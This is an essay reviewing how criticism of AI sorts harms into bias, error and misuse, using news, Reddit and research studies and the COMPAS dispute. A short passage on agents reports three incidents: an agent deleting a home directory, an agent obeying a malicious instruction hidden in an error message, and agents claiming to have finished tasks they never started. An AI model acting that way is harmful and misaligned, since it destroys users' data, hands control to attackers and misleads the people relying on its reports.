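# Categories of harm in criticism of AI, and the risks they leave out

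## How bias, error and misuse became the usual categories

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort its harms into bias, error and misuse. Journalists made the bias category famous in May 2016, machine learning researchers defined a version of the error category a month later, and a group concerned with security set out the misuse category in 2018. Two separate questions are whether critics really organise their criticism this way and, if so, which harms they miss.

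### Harm, risk and taxonomy

A harm is a setback to someone's interests that has already happened. A risk is a possible harm, judged by its likelihood and severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an advanced AI model is safe, takes nearly the same definition of risk from safety engineering, along with the word "hazard" for a potential source of harm. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), makes a similar distinction between an AI "incident", which has led to actual harm, and an AI "hazard", which could. The OECD's list of relevant harms includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

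People disagree about how much else to count as harm. Safety engineers look mainly for physical and environmental harm, and increasingly for some psychological harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) takes a much wider view, starting from the "adverse lived experiences" that follow when an organisation puts a system to use. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, separate harms from wrongs and hold that only a wrong necessarily involves a moral judgement. A translator who loses work to a program that translates well has been harmed, whether or not anyone has done wrong.

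A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for deciding what belongs in each. People build taxonomies to simplify a crowded subject and find gaps in it. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected the existing taxonomies of AI risk in *The AI Risk Repository* and found that they conflict, and that even a shared word such as "privacy" can refer to different things. Bias, error and misuse barely amount to a taxonomy in this sense, because critics use the labels without any agreed rule for cases that fit two of them. For example, a face recognition program that fails more often for one ethnic group presumably shows both bias and error.

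### What each category picks out

A system is biased when it treats or portrays some groups worse than others, or works less well for them. For example, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that a program used to predict reoffending in Broward County, Florida, wrongly rated 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who did not reoffend.

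An error is a system's failure at the task its makers built or sold it to do. When the United States adopted the identification service ID.me for unemployment benefits, the software failed to recognise the face of a claimant, Bill Baine, who then went months without payment (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022, *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*).

Misuse means deliberately using a system to cause harm, as when a fraudster uses speech synthesis to impersonate someone the victim trusts.

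The category a critic chooses largely determines what the critic does next. A critic who suspects bias compares groups to see whom the system treats worse, and wants the developer to correct the model or its data. One who suspects error looks for the part that failed and asks for something more reliable. One who suspects misuse looks for a person who meant harm and tries to stop them. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes this pattern for accidents and misuse. Policymakers who think in terms of misuse try to change a malicious person's motives, incentives or access to the technology, for instance by reviewing AI research before publication. Those who think in terms of accidents want a more patient, competent or cautious engineer, and systems that people can inspect and that can handle unfamiliar conditions.

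Many people who complain about bias in AI reject the narrow reading of their complaint, that the model should be corrected. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes AI ethics researchers as tracing biased results to institutions that carry old inequalities into new software, and therefore asking for regulation and for the people affected to have a say in design.

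In the ID.me case, the choice of label changes how the result is judged. In the three weeks after the service was introduced, the number of people receiving unemployment benefits fell by 40%. Officials presumed that some of those who dropped off the rolls were fraudsters, and their removal would be a success against misuse. Others were genuine claimants, and their removal was an error. Nobody knows the proportions. It is also unclear whether a better face matcher would have helped Baine. The online queue for a virtual appointment showed a wait of 2 hours and 47 minutes that never changed, and the case moved forward only after a journalist guessed that the internet connection was at fault and suggested a public library in another town.

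### Where the categories came from

ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, obtained the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked which of them faced new charges over the next two years. COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe, calculated the scores from 137 questions, none of which asked about race. The program made mistakes about black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but it tended to overrate the danger from black defendants and underrate the danger from white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

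The investigation gave other critics a pattern to follow, which was to compare one group's number with another's. Research on the social effects of algorithms had begun earlier, but *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says it gained real momentum when systems in everyday use began to produce visible, documented harms. By 2018 the field had two conferences, one on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) and one on AI, ethics and society (AIES).

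The second category, error, was framed more technically. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) used the word "accidents" for cases where a designer has a task in mind and the system they build for it produces harmful and unexpected results. The paper sorted accidents by where the process goes wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example.

- The designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward for an office free of visible mess might switch off its own vision, and one that earns reward only for speed might knock over a vase on the way.
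- The objective may be right but too expensive to check often. The robot ought to throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, yet it cannot ask the staff about every object.
- The objective may be right and the learning may still go wrong. While trying out mopping strategies the robot might put a wet mop in an electrical socket, or it might carry habits that worked in an office onto a factory floor.

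An engineer could in principle fix all of these errors. Critics use "error" more loosely, for any system that does its job badly, but the word still implies an engineering solution. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) applied the vocabulary of accidents to real cases and found that it only partly fitted a range of them. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its perception system had failed to identify the woman crossing the road, but federal investigators attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture".

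Amodei and colleagues also mentioned fairness, privacy and security, and said they strongly supported work on them, but set them aside as different problems. Bias and accidents thus had separate literatures almost from the start.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gave misuse its own treatment in February 2018, drawing on an Oxford workshop and the research that followed. Its 26 authors came from universities, OpenAI, think tanks and civil liberties groups. They examined how people or organisations could use AI to undermine others' security, through digital attacks such as automated hacking, physical attacks such as armed drones, and political attacks such as mass surveillance and targeted propaganda. They presented the subject as neglected, writing that earlier work had paid more attention to "unintentional forms of AI misuse such as algorithmic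 bias". Hardly anyone would now classify bias as a type of misuse, as that phrase does.

Brundage and colleagues also excluded mass unemployment from their paper, along with a race between developers who cut corners on safety without meaning any harm. They left such threats for others to study, but called them real, important and urgent.

A year later, in a February 2019 article for a policy audience, Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the division into misuse risks and accident risks "a prevailing approach in the field", citing introductory texts and comments by scholars and journalists. They objected to it because they thought competition and incentives can make AI dangerous even when nothing malfunctions and nobody misuses anything. Brundage and colleagues had already made the same division in their malicious use report, leaving unintended harm to AI safety researchers and covering intended harm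 themselves. This supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe's description, although critics have some reason to exaggerate how widely a scheme is accepted. The circle of contributors was also small. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both the accidents paper and the malicious use report, and Allan Dafoe worked on both the report and the 2019 article.

Bias never had a settled place in the division between error and misuse. It was a separate field in 2016 and a kind of misuse in 2018, and in 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote of "accidental algorithmic bias", which puts it with the errors. The familiar trio looks like a later combination of two traditions. Official writing has since divided the risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps misuse and malfunctions but adds systemic risks as its third category, meaning those that arise from widespread deployment across society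 and the economy. The report notes that the categories overlap and do not cover everything.

### Two research communities

The two traditions correspond roughly to two groups of researchers. Those in AI ethics concentrate on injustice and on harm that existing systems already cause. Those in AI safety concentrate on risks from increasingly capable systems, including human extinction. Roytburg and Miller trace the safety side to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning their worries into a technical programme. Across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed inside one community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers and classed 95.4% as disengaged from the other field. However, a language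 model did most of the scoring, and a paper that cites the other field only in passing still counts as disengaged. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers refer to the other field. A low score may also reflect a narrow topic rather than a refusal to engage. Misuse is no longer only one group's concern, since both communities increasingly publish on it.

### The complaint of 2023

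Some researchers who study the social effects of AI came to think that the vocabulary for describing its harms had become too small. In *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms*, Metcalf, Moss and Singh (2023) complained that surveillance, bias and opacity had become the usual terms for harm from algorithms, and that these covered only a small part of the damage. The list of remedies had shrunk accordingly. The argument is that people can defend themselves only against harms they can describe.

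The essay introduced work from a workshop held by the research institute Data & Society in March 2022. Participants discussed fifteen draft papers on harms that governance had overlooked, including some in medicine, in child protective services and to the natural environment. *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms*, the institute's page on the workshop, also offers an explanation for the narrowing. Privacy and unfairness had received most of the attention, and developers could most easily see a technical fix for them. Thomas and Bartolo had made a similar point in 2022 with an example from the pandemic. They argued that Western leaders were slow to accept that the virus was airborne partly because hand-washing suited a belief in individual responsibility and clean indoor air did not. This is plausible, though an example from public health cannot show that the same thing happened in AI.

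Only bias is both one of the three watchwords and one of the three categories at issue here. Surveillance may involve no error, and many of the firms and governments that practise it would deny that they are misusing anything. Opacity is mostly a reason why people cannot find or contest some other harm. Northpointe, for example, kept its calculations private, so defendants could not see how it had produced their scores. The complaint supports the idea that critics had settled on a short list, but it is some evidence against that list being bias, error and misuse. It is also the judgement of three well-placed observers, and testing it would require a count of the harms that critics raised.

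### A common measure

Counting requires categories that different studies share. Several research teams have used the seven domains of the AI Risk Repository, a database built from earlier frameworks by a team centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the published version, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, count 1,725 risks from 74 such frameworks. The domains, which divide further into 24 subdomains, appear as follows in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*:

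1. Discrimination and toxicity: unfair treatment, exposure to harmful content, and unequal performance across groups.
2. Privacy and security: leaks of personal information, and attacks on AI systems.
3. Misinformation: false or misleading output, and the loss of a shared picture of reality.
4. Malicious actors: disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks and weapons.
5. Human-computer interaction: overreliance on AI, and loss of human agency.
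6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm: concentrated power, inequality, worse jobs, racing between developers, weak governance, and damage to the environment.
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations: unreliable or opaque systems, dangerous capabilities, AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, risks from several AI systems interacting, and the welfare of AI systems themselves.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used the domains to compare the risks developers mention with those researchers list and those that have resulted in reported harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, took its risk definitions from the same source. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, includes automatically generated domain labels.

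Bias falls mostly under discrimination and toxicity, misuse under malicious actors, and error partly under misinformation and partly under system failures. Much of the rest, such as overreliance or concentrated power, does not clearly fit under bias, error or misuse. The domains also overlap. When Rao and colleagues had a language model sort the repository's own risks, its labels matched the human ones 83% of the time, and many of the mismatches were risks that could reasonably go in either of two domains. Small differences between domains in such studies therefore deserve little weight.

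## Which harms journalists, users and researchers write about

If criticism of AI falls mainly into the categories of bias, error and misuse, most of the harms people write about should fit one of them. News coverage, Reddit posts and research papers can test this, and databases of AI incidents provide weaker evidence. News coverage partly supports the idea, since roughly half of the harms journalists describe fit the three categories. Jobs, privacy and regulation account for much of the rest. Reddit users complain far more about errors than about bias or misuse.

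### News from six countries

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) counted the harms described in English-language news from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched GDELT, an index of online news, for 40 terms such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "predictive policing". After removing press-release sites and aggregators, they had links to 178,172 articles. They could retrieve the text of only 31,252, because the others had gone offline or were behind a paywall or sign-up page.

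GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, picked out the articles that described some effect of AI, summarized each negative effect in one sentence, and assigned each summary to one of the seven domains of the MIT taxonomy. This gave 36,793 negative impacts from 12,385 articles. An "impact" could be something that had happened or something people feared, so the count mixes harms with risks. The researchers labelled 300 impacts themselves as a check, and GPT-4o scored 0.90 against their labels on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its lowest score was 0.76, for human-computer interaction.

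The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mention each domain. One article can count under several domains. The last column comes from adding the country counts.

| Domain | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 | 36 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 | 33 |
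| Discrimination and toxicity | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 | 20 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

Socioeconomic and environmental harm ranks first overall because nearly two-thirds of the articles come from the United States. In the UK, India, Australia and Israel, more articles mention misuse. Without the American articles, misuse leads by 37% to 34%. Human-computer interaction, which covers overreliance on AI and loss of human agency, ranks last in every country.

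Some of the differences between countries may come from the choice of publications. The Jerusalem Post supplied 71% of the Israeli articles, and the Daily Maverick supplied 72% of the South African ones. Business publications (Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC) together supplied 30% of the American articles, which may help explain why economic harm ranks so high in that sample.

About 60% of the domain labels that the articles received fit the three categories of bias, error and misuse, if discrimination and toxicity count as bias, and misinformation and system failures count as error. That figure is probably too high. The domain for system failures includes warnings about human extinction, for example, which few people would call an error in the ordinary sense. But some of the privacy stories concern leaks or hacking, which could reasonably count as error or misuse.

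### Bias on the left and on the right

Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination and toxicity in 36% of their articles about AI's harms, compared with 25% for left-wing outlets. Right-wing outlets also mentioned misuse more often (43% against 36%) and socioeconomic harm less often (26% against 37%). Outlets slightly right of centre mentioned socioeconomic harm most often, in 40% of their articles, so there was no steady trend from left to right.

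Right-wing and left-wing outlets both wrote about biased AI, but they focused on different victims. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had pictured America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT might be skewed against conservatives because it had learned from Wikipedia. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour. They also covered Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested while she was eight months pregnant, after face recognition software flagged her as a carjacking suspect.

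Left-wing and right-wing outlets also differed on misuse. Writers on the right worried that the government would use AI to push a left-wing agenda and remove conservative opinion from the internet, while those on the left worried about extremist content and false claims of voter fraud. When covering system failures, left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, and right-wing outlets wrote more about AI that might escape control or destroy humanity.

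So bias and misuse are familiar categories across American politics, but people who use the same category may have different complaints. Correcting Gemini's images of the founding fathers would not have helped Woodruff. The right-wing sample is also small, with fewer than 500 articles, most of them from five websites, so the interests of a few editors could account for part of the gap.

### What the largest domain contains

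The MIT domain for socioeconomic and environmental harm ranges from job losses to carbon emissions, so a high score for it does not mean that journalists write much about every part of it.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) had already applied finer categories to news from 27 countries. It used the same dates, database and model (GPT-4o) as the six-country study, so the two are not independent. The model found 47,731 negative impacts in 16,312 articles. The researchers started from a taxonomy based on government and company policies, but had to add 16 categories for harms that journalists raised and the taxonomy lacked, including environmental damage, overreliance, emotional harm and human extinction.

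Two of the researchers coded 1,060 of the impacts by hand and judged that 97 of them (9%) did not describe a negative impact. GPT-4o flagged only about 5 of these. The six-country study relied on the same kind of automatic summary, so its totals probably also include some items that are not negative impacts.

That leaves 963 real impacts. Sorting them into bias, error and misuse takes some judgement, but a generous version might go like this:

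- Bias covers discrimination and hateful output.
- Error covers false information, malfunctions, outages, dangers to physical safety, and the use of AI for tasks too critical for it.
- Misuse covers deception, political manipulation, state repression, crime, security attacks, defamation, violent or sexual content, and the exploitation of children.

Even so, only 422 of the 963 impacts (44%) fit. Among the rest, the largest group is economic harm (140), followed by privacy (72), problems with regulation (65), and fundamental rights such as free expression and intellectual property (50). Discrimination itself accounts for just 37.

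These figures suggest that the socioeconomic domain is prominent in the six-country study mostly because of jobs, markets and regulation. Environmental harm made up 1.2% of the impacts that GPT-4o labelled in the 27 countries. That low figure is fairly trustworthy, because the model correctly identified all 18 environmental examples in the hand-coded sample. It perplexed Allaham and colleagues, given how heated the wider debate about climate policy was. The articles stop in October 2024, so the figure does not describe coverage since then.

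The concentration of power is harder to count. GPT-4o classified 1.0% of impacts as "structure/power", which covers a few companies or governments gaining control of AI and its benefits. But it found only about 6 of the 22 examples in the hand-coded sample, where the category's share was 2.1%, and the researchers left the category out of their main analysis. Each impact could also have only one label, so a story about a few firms dominating a market might have been counted as economic harm. The true share may well be two or three times what the model reported, which would still be small.

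Extinction and the loss of control over AI appeared in 7.2% of articles, about four times the share for the environment (1.9%) but too few to suggest a press obsessed with doomsday. The ranking of harms was broadly the same in Africa, Asia, Europe, the Middle East, North America and Oceania. The researchers suggest that editors everywhere may share an idea of what counts as news, or that the technology industry may influence coverage. A simpler explanation is that all the articles were in English and free to read, so the outlets were presumably more alike than the world's press as a whole.

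### What Reddit users complain about

Newspapers report what editors think will interest other people, while Reddit users are more likely to write about their own lives. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 from the 1,000 subreddits (topic forums) where complaints about AI were most common. They then used a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to select about 575,000 posts that described a harm from AI or serious distress about one.

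The team derived its categories from the posts rather than from an existing taxonomy. The model pulled short descriptions of harm out of the posts, merged the duplicates, and arranged the 20,000 most common descriptions into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. It then assigned the posts to them, and a post could belong to several.

| Category | Posts | Share of posts | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
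| User frustration | 259,820 | 45% | Minor annoyances |
| False or inaccurate output | 94,005 | 16% | Failure to follow instructions |
| Psychological distress | 82,024 | 14% | Anxiety about AI and the future |
| Technical glitches and outages | 80,345 | 14% | Bugs and crashes |
| Platform rules and lack of appeal | 77,704 | 14% | Wrongly blocked content |
| Privacy violations | 73,815 | 13% | Exposure of personal information |
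| Algorithmic bias and unfairness | 70,157 | 12% | Treatment of gig workers |
| Financial harm and scams | 65,094 | 11% | Job losses |
| AI agents and devices | 50,670 | 9% | Malfunctioning smart devices and robots |
| Misleading content | 45,170 | 8% | Deepfakes |
| Cybersecurity | 14,181 | 2% | Attacks that trick an AI with hidden or hostile instructions |
| Intellectual property | 9,157 | 2% | Copying an artist's style |

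In a test on 100 posts, the filter caught 97% of the real complaints about harm, but 30% of the posts it accepted were not real complaints. The model's category labels are also rough. Two researchers checked the labels on 60 posts and agreed with each other only 72% of the time before discussing their differences, though they eventually judged 89% of the labels correct.

Errors such as wrong answers, ignored instructions, crashes and failed tasks dominate the complaints. They fill several of the categories and cause much of the frustration. Many of these complaints barely count as harm, if harm means a setback to someone's interests. The largest subcategory, with 99,458 posts, covers problems like odd formatting and long-winded answers. Rowe and colleagues accept that ordinary product improvement could deal with many of the complaints in this category.

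Posts labelled as bias make up 12% of the total, but most of them are not about discrimination against a demographic group. Almost half come from delivery drivers, data labellers and other gig workers who object to how an algorithm sets their pay or rates their work. One driver described accepting an order at 2.45pm, being told to collect it by 2.43pm, and losing marks for lateness. Another 24,925 posts concern recommendation systems. Demographic discrimination, the kind of bias that ProPublica made famous, appears in 5,546 posts, or about 1% of the total, and a further 5,380 are about automated hiring. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the people most likely to suffer discrimination may be missing from the sample.

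Misuse is far less common in the posts than in the news. Scams and impersonation appear in 16,076 posts (3%) and deepfakes in 14,929 (also 3%), many of which concern sexual images made without the subject's consent. Political disinformation appears in only 2,087 posts (0.4%), probably because more than 70% of the posts describe harm to the writer, and people can more easily tell when they have lost money to fraud than when propaganda has damaged their democracy. The news samples also covered the months before the 2024 American election, when journalists had a particular reason to write about propaganda.

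Psychological harm appears less prominent in the news, where human-computer interaction ranks last at 9%, than on Reddit, where psychological distress ranks third at 14%. The comparison is not quite fair, because half of the Reddit category is anxiety about AI in general, including fear of losing work. Addiction to chatbots, grief over lost chatbot companions, and severe mental health crises together account for at most 33,000 posts, or just under 6%, which is still more than twice the number about deepfakes.

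### What the expert list and the Reddit list each lack

Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. They judged that the Reddit list fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and did not cover 3: the centralisation of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Reddit users mentioned all three, but too rarely for the model to create a category for any of them.

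This result is more limited than it sounds. The model built the list from the most common complaints, so any harm that people rarely discuss was bound to drop out. People are also unlikely to tell personal stories about the concentration of power. Someone who pays more for a service because one company has no competitors will probably complain about the price. There were 41,891 posts complaining about subscriptions and paywalls. Some of these complaints might be due to market power, but there is no way to tell from the count.

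The team also listed harms that they had found on Reddit and not in the MIT taxonomy:

- unfair treatment of gig workers by the algorithms that manage them
- companies using people's data to train AI through settings that are hard to find or that switch themselves back on
- extra work for employees whose managers adopt AI before it is ready
- grief when a company changes or withdraws an AI companion

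Two of these are more specific versions of harms already on the expert list. When the researchers matched the two lists item by item, they put gig workers' complaints under inequality and poor-quality employment, and the use of people's data under the devaluation of human effort. Grief over a companion is the most likely to be a real gap, since they found no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed.

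That grief also shows a problem with the three categories, because it doesn't fit clearly into any of them. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew GPT-4o, the model that many users had been talking to for months. Posts about grief rose sharply. OpenAI soon brought the old model back, then retired it for good in February 2026, and the posts rose again. One user wrote of a grief that "lives in a little corner of my heart". Nobody had misused GPT-4o, and it hadn't malfunctioned, since OpenAI retired it as a deliberate business decision. The decision didn't single out any group either, unless people who had grown attached to the model count as one.

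Premature adoption at work is a more mixed case. Employees described executives who did not know what AI could do but ordered them to use it, and who left them to work out the details and correct the results. If the software cannot do the job, error is part of the problem, but the employees blamed the order at least as much as the software, and a better model would not have given them the training or time they lacked.

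### How complaints have changed since 2024

The news samples end in October 2024, when most AI users were typing questions to a chatbot. The Reddit posts run to June 2026, a period that includes the spread of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions on a user's behalf.

Complaints about agents and their security rose sharply in early 2026, soon after tools that could operate a person's computer became widely available. One user found that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Another agent, while trying to install software, followed a malicious instruction hidden in an error message as if it were the fix, which let a hacker into the computer. Other users said an agent had reported finishing a task it had never started. Rowe and colleagues conclude that people worry about what an agent can do, whether they can tell what it has done, and whether they can stop it.

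The hacked computer is also hard to classify as either error or misuse. It is misuse because an attacker planted the instruction, and an error because the agent should not have obeyed it. Both descriptions are correct, but they suggest different remedies.

Complaints that companies had oversold AI grew more steadily as a share of all posts over the 18 months. Posts about every kind of harm also became more frequent, but the choice of forums may exaggerate this. The team picked the 1,000 subreddits with the highest proportion of AI complaints in May and June 2026, the last two months of the period. This method would include forums where people had only recently started discussing AI, but miss those where people complained a lot in early 2025 and then lost interest, so the sharp jumps after particular events are better evidence of change than the general rise.

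### What researchers study

Research papers match the three categories more closely than Reddit does, though AI ethics and AI safety papers cover different categories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences with 1,780 safety papers. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so the safety papers came from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

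Ethics papers and safety papers each use some words that rarely appear in the other group. Ethics papers use words such as injustice, racial disparity and facial recognition. They also discuss workers under algorithmic management, the unequal effects of climate damage, data collection without consent, and people who have no way to challenge an automated decision. Safety papers cover catastrophic risk, software bugs, and systems that fail in conditions unlike those they were trained in. They also cover problems that have no everyday name, such as an outsider tampering with the signal meant to reward an AI system for good work, or a model writing out reasoning that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

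Ethics researchers do most of the work on bias, and safety researchers do most of the work on technical error. On misuse, safety researchers have long studied how people get around a model's safeguards, and similar work now appears at the ethics conferences. Both fields also write about opaque systems, unreliable tests and weak regulation, but with different aims. Ethics researchers usually treat regulation as a way to hold someone responsible, while safety researchers tend to want it to make systems more reliable.

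One of the two researchers gave each paper up to three risk labels after reading its title and abstract, and no second person checked the labels. The researchers classed nearly all the papers as disengaged from the other field. Of those, 35% dealt with discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, and 27% had a label that combines automation, unequal access and environmental harm. Bias is therefore prominent in this literature, but so are some harms outside the three categories. The researchers deliberately made the sample half ethics and half safety, and the percentages would change if that balance did.

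The figure of 95.4% for disengaged papers comes from a different procedure. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it discussed the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The researchers treated scores of 1 or 2 as low. They then scored 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately. Where they disagreed, they read the model's explanation and changed their own score if it persuaded them. Agreement rose to a level that researchers usually call substantial, but some of that rise must come from people deferring to the model they were supposed to be checking. The exact percentage might change under a stricter test, but the general finding that few papers engage closely with the other field would probably hold.

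Only 163 papers did more than mention the other field in passing, and 32 of those rejected its outlook. Most of the 32 were ethics papers. Some argued that talk of AI escaping control assumes abilities that real systems often lack, or that it draws attention away from people whom existing systems already hurt. Papers from both fields in this group tended to discuss values and regulation and to avoid engineering. One in five of the papers that did not engage with the other field proposed ways to make models withstand attack or unfamiliar conditions, but none of the 32 did, and neither did any of the 59 that seriously tried to join the two fields.

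Structural risk comes from the way many people and organisations interact. About one in seven of the 163 papers discussed one example, how competition pushes developers to neglect safety. Only six discussed another, the dangers of many AI systems acting together, such as collusion or all of them failing at once. The researchers did not analyse the other 3,400 or so papers in this detail, so it is unclear how often those raised the same subjects.

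### Why incident databases favour certain harms

Incident databases are meant to record what AI has done. The two best known differ about tenfold in size because they collect incidents differently, and neither total is an estimate of how often AI causes harm. According to Rowe and colleagues, the AI Incident Database holds more than 1,600 reports, which people submit from news, industry and academic sources. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor lists more than 17,000 incidents, which it collects automatically from news outlets around the world using language models.

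Both depend heavily on journalism, and a harm becomes a news story only if somebody notices it and connects it to AI, a reporter hears about it and can establish the facts, and an editor finds it interesting. The arrest of Porcha Woodruff easily met these conditions. It happened to an identifiable woman on a particular day, and the police had used a particular piece of software.

One of the job applicants on Reddit spent nearly an hour recording answers to a dark screen and received a standard rejection within five minutes of submitting them. The applicant concluded that an AI had made the decision, which is plausible, but could not prove it and had no way of finding the other people the same system had turned down. Hundreds of such rejections might never appear in a database. A gradual fall in translators' pay is even less likely to appear, because it doesn't happen on a particular day and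 no single system causes it. When a few companies gain control of an industry, it may be impossible to name a victim.

This selection favours error, misuse and cases of bias with a clear victim over most harms outside the three categories. But a determined newsroom can uncover a pattern that no individual could see. ProPublica did so by analysing 7,000 risk scores, and reporters in the Netherlands helped to expose a scandal over childcare benefits. Such investigations are slow and expensive, and they still require someone to suspect a problem first.

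Agreement between incident databases and news studies is also weaker evidence than it appears. Allaham and colleagues took some of their search terms from 2,724 articles attached to 529 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which had itself drawn on the press. Their list also included "artificial intelligence", so the search could still find articles about other harms, but a harm that journalists had overlooked from the start was unlikely to appear in either the database or the study.

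## Bias: what the category captures and where it stops

People call several different harms "bias". A family that a mortgage algorithm wrongly turns down may miss out on a home. When Gemini pictured America's founding fathers as people of colour, the complaint was about how the pictures portrayed a group, not a material loss. A face recognition program that fails more often on dark skin gives people with dark skin a worse product.

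### Lost opportunities, portrayal and worse service

*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali) takes its names for these harms from *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. Allocative harm means that someone loses access to a job, a loan, housing, medical care or some other opportunity. Representational harm means that a system reinforces a stereotype, demeans a group or leaves it out. Quality-of-service harm means that a system performs worse for people of a particular race, gender or disability, so they must make extra effort or go without. The harms can overlap. When a program that controls access to unemployment benefits cannot recognise someone's face, the poor service also costs that person money.

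Researchers measure allocative harm by comparing decisions. If they have an organisation's records, they can check how often each group gets the loan or the job, and how often the decisions turn out to be wrong. Otherwise, they can send out identical applications under different names. Bertrand and Mullainathan did this in a study published in 2004, answering job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applications with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same method on chatbots, asking them among other things how qualified a candidate is.

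Representational harm is harder to measure because there is no decision to count. Researchers usually collect a large sample of a system's output and compare the words or images it attaches to each group, but somebody still has to judge which differences are demeaning. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a study of reference letters written by language models, "Kelly is a warm person, Joseph is a role model".

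Quality of service is the simplest to measure. Testers run the system on examples with known answers and compare its accuracy across groups. This works only if the examples include enough people from each group, and Tantalaki and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative test set can hide a disparity.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS concerned allocative harm, because Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. COMPAS gave each defendant a score from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated 5 or more as "higher risk". The counts below cover everyone with two years of follow-up and come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. "Reoffended" means a new arrest within those two years.

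| Outcome and rating | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they went on to reoffend, then compared their COMPAS ratings. Its headline finding was that COMPAS had rated 45% of black non-reoffenders (805 of 1,795) as higher risk, compared with 23% of white ones (349 of 1,488). COMPAS made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, rating 48% of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28% of black ones.

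Northpointe compared defendants who had the same rating, because a judge knows the rating but not whether the defendant will reoffend. Among those rated higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so the rating meant much the same for both groups. Statisticians call this predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica preferred a related test, calibration, which requires each score from 1 to 10 to carry the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Chouldechova (2017) checked these claims on ProPublica's data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. COMPAS was roughly calibrated and had predictive parity at the disputed cut-offs, but its error rates differed between the races even at the stricter cut-off that some critics wanted.

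ProPublica replied to Northpointe that the scores look very different to the people they wrongly mark as future criminals. ProPublica did make a mistake in assembling its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). But the mistake hardly affected the false positive rates, so the main finding still holds.

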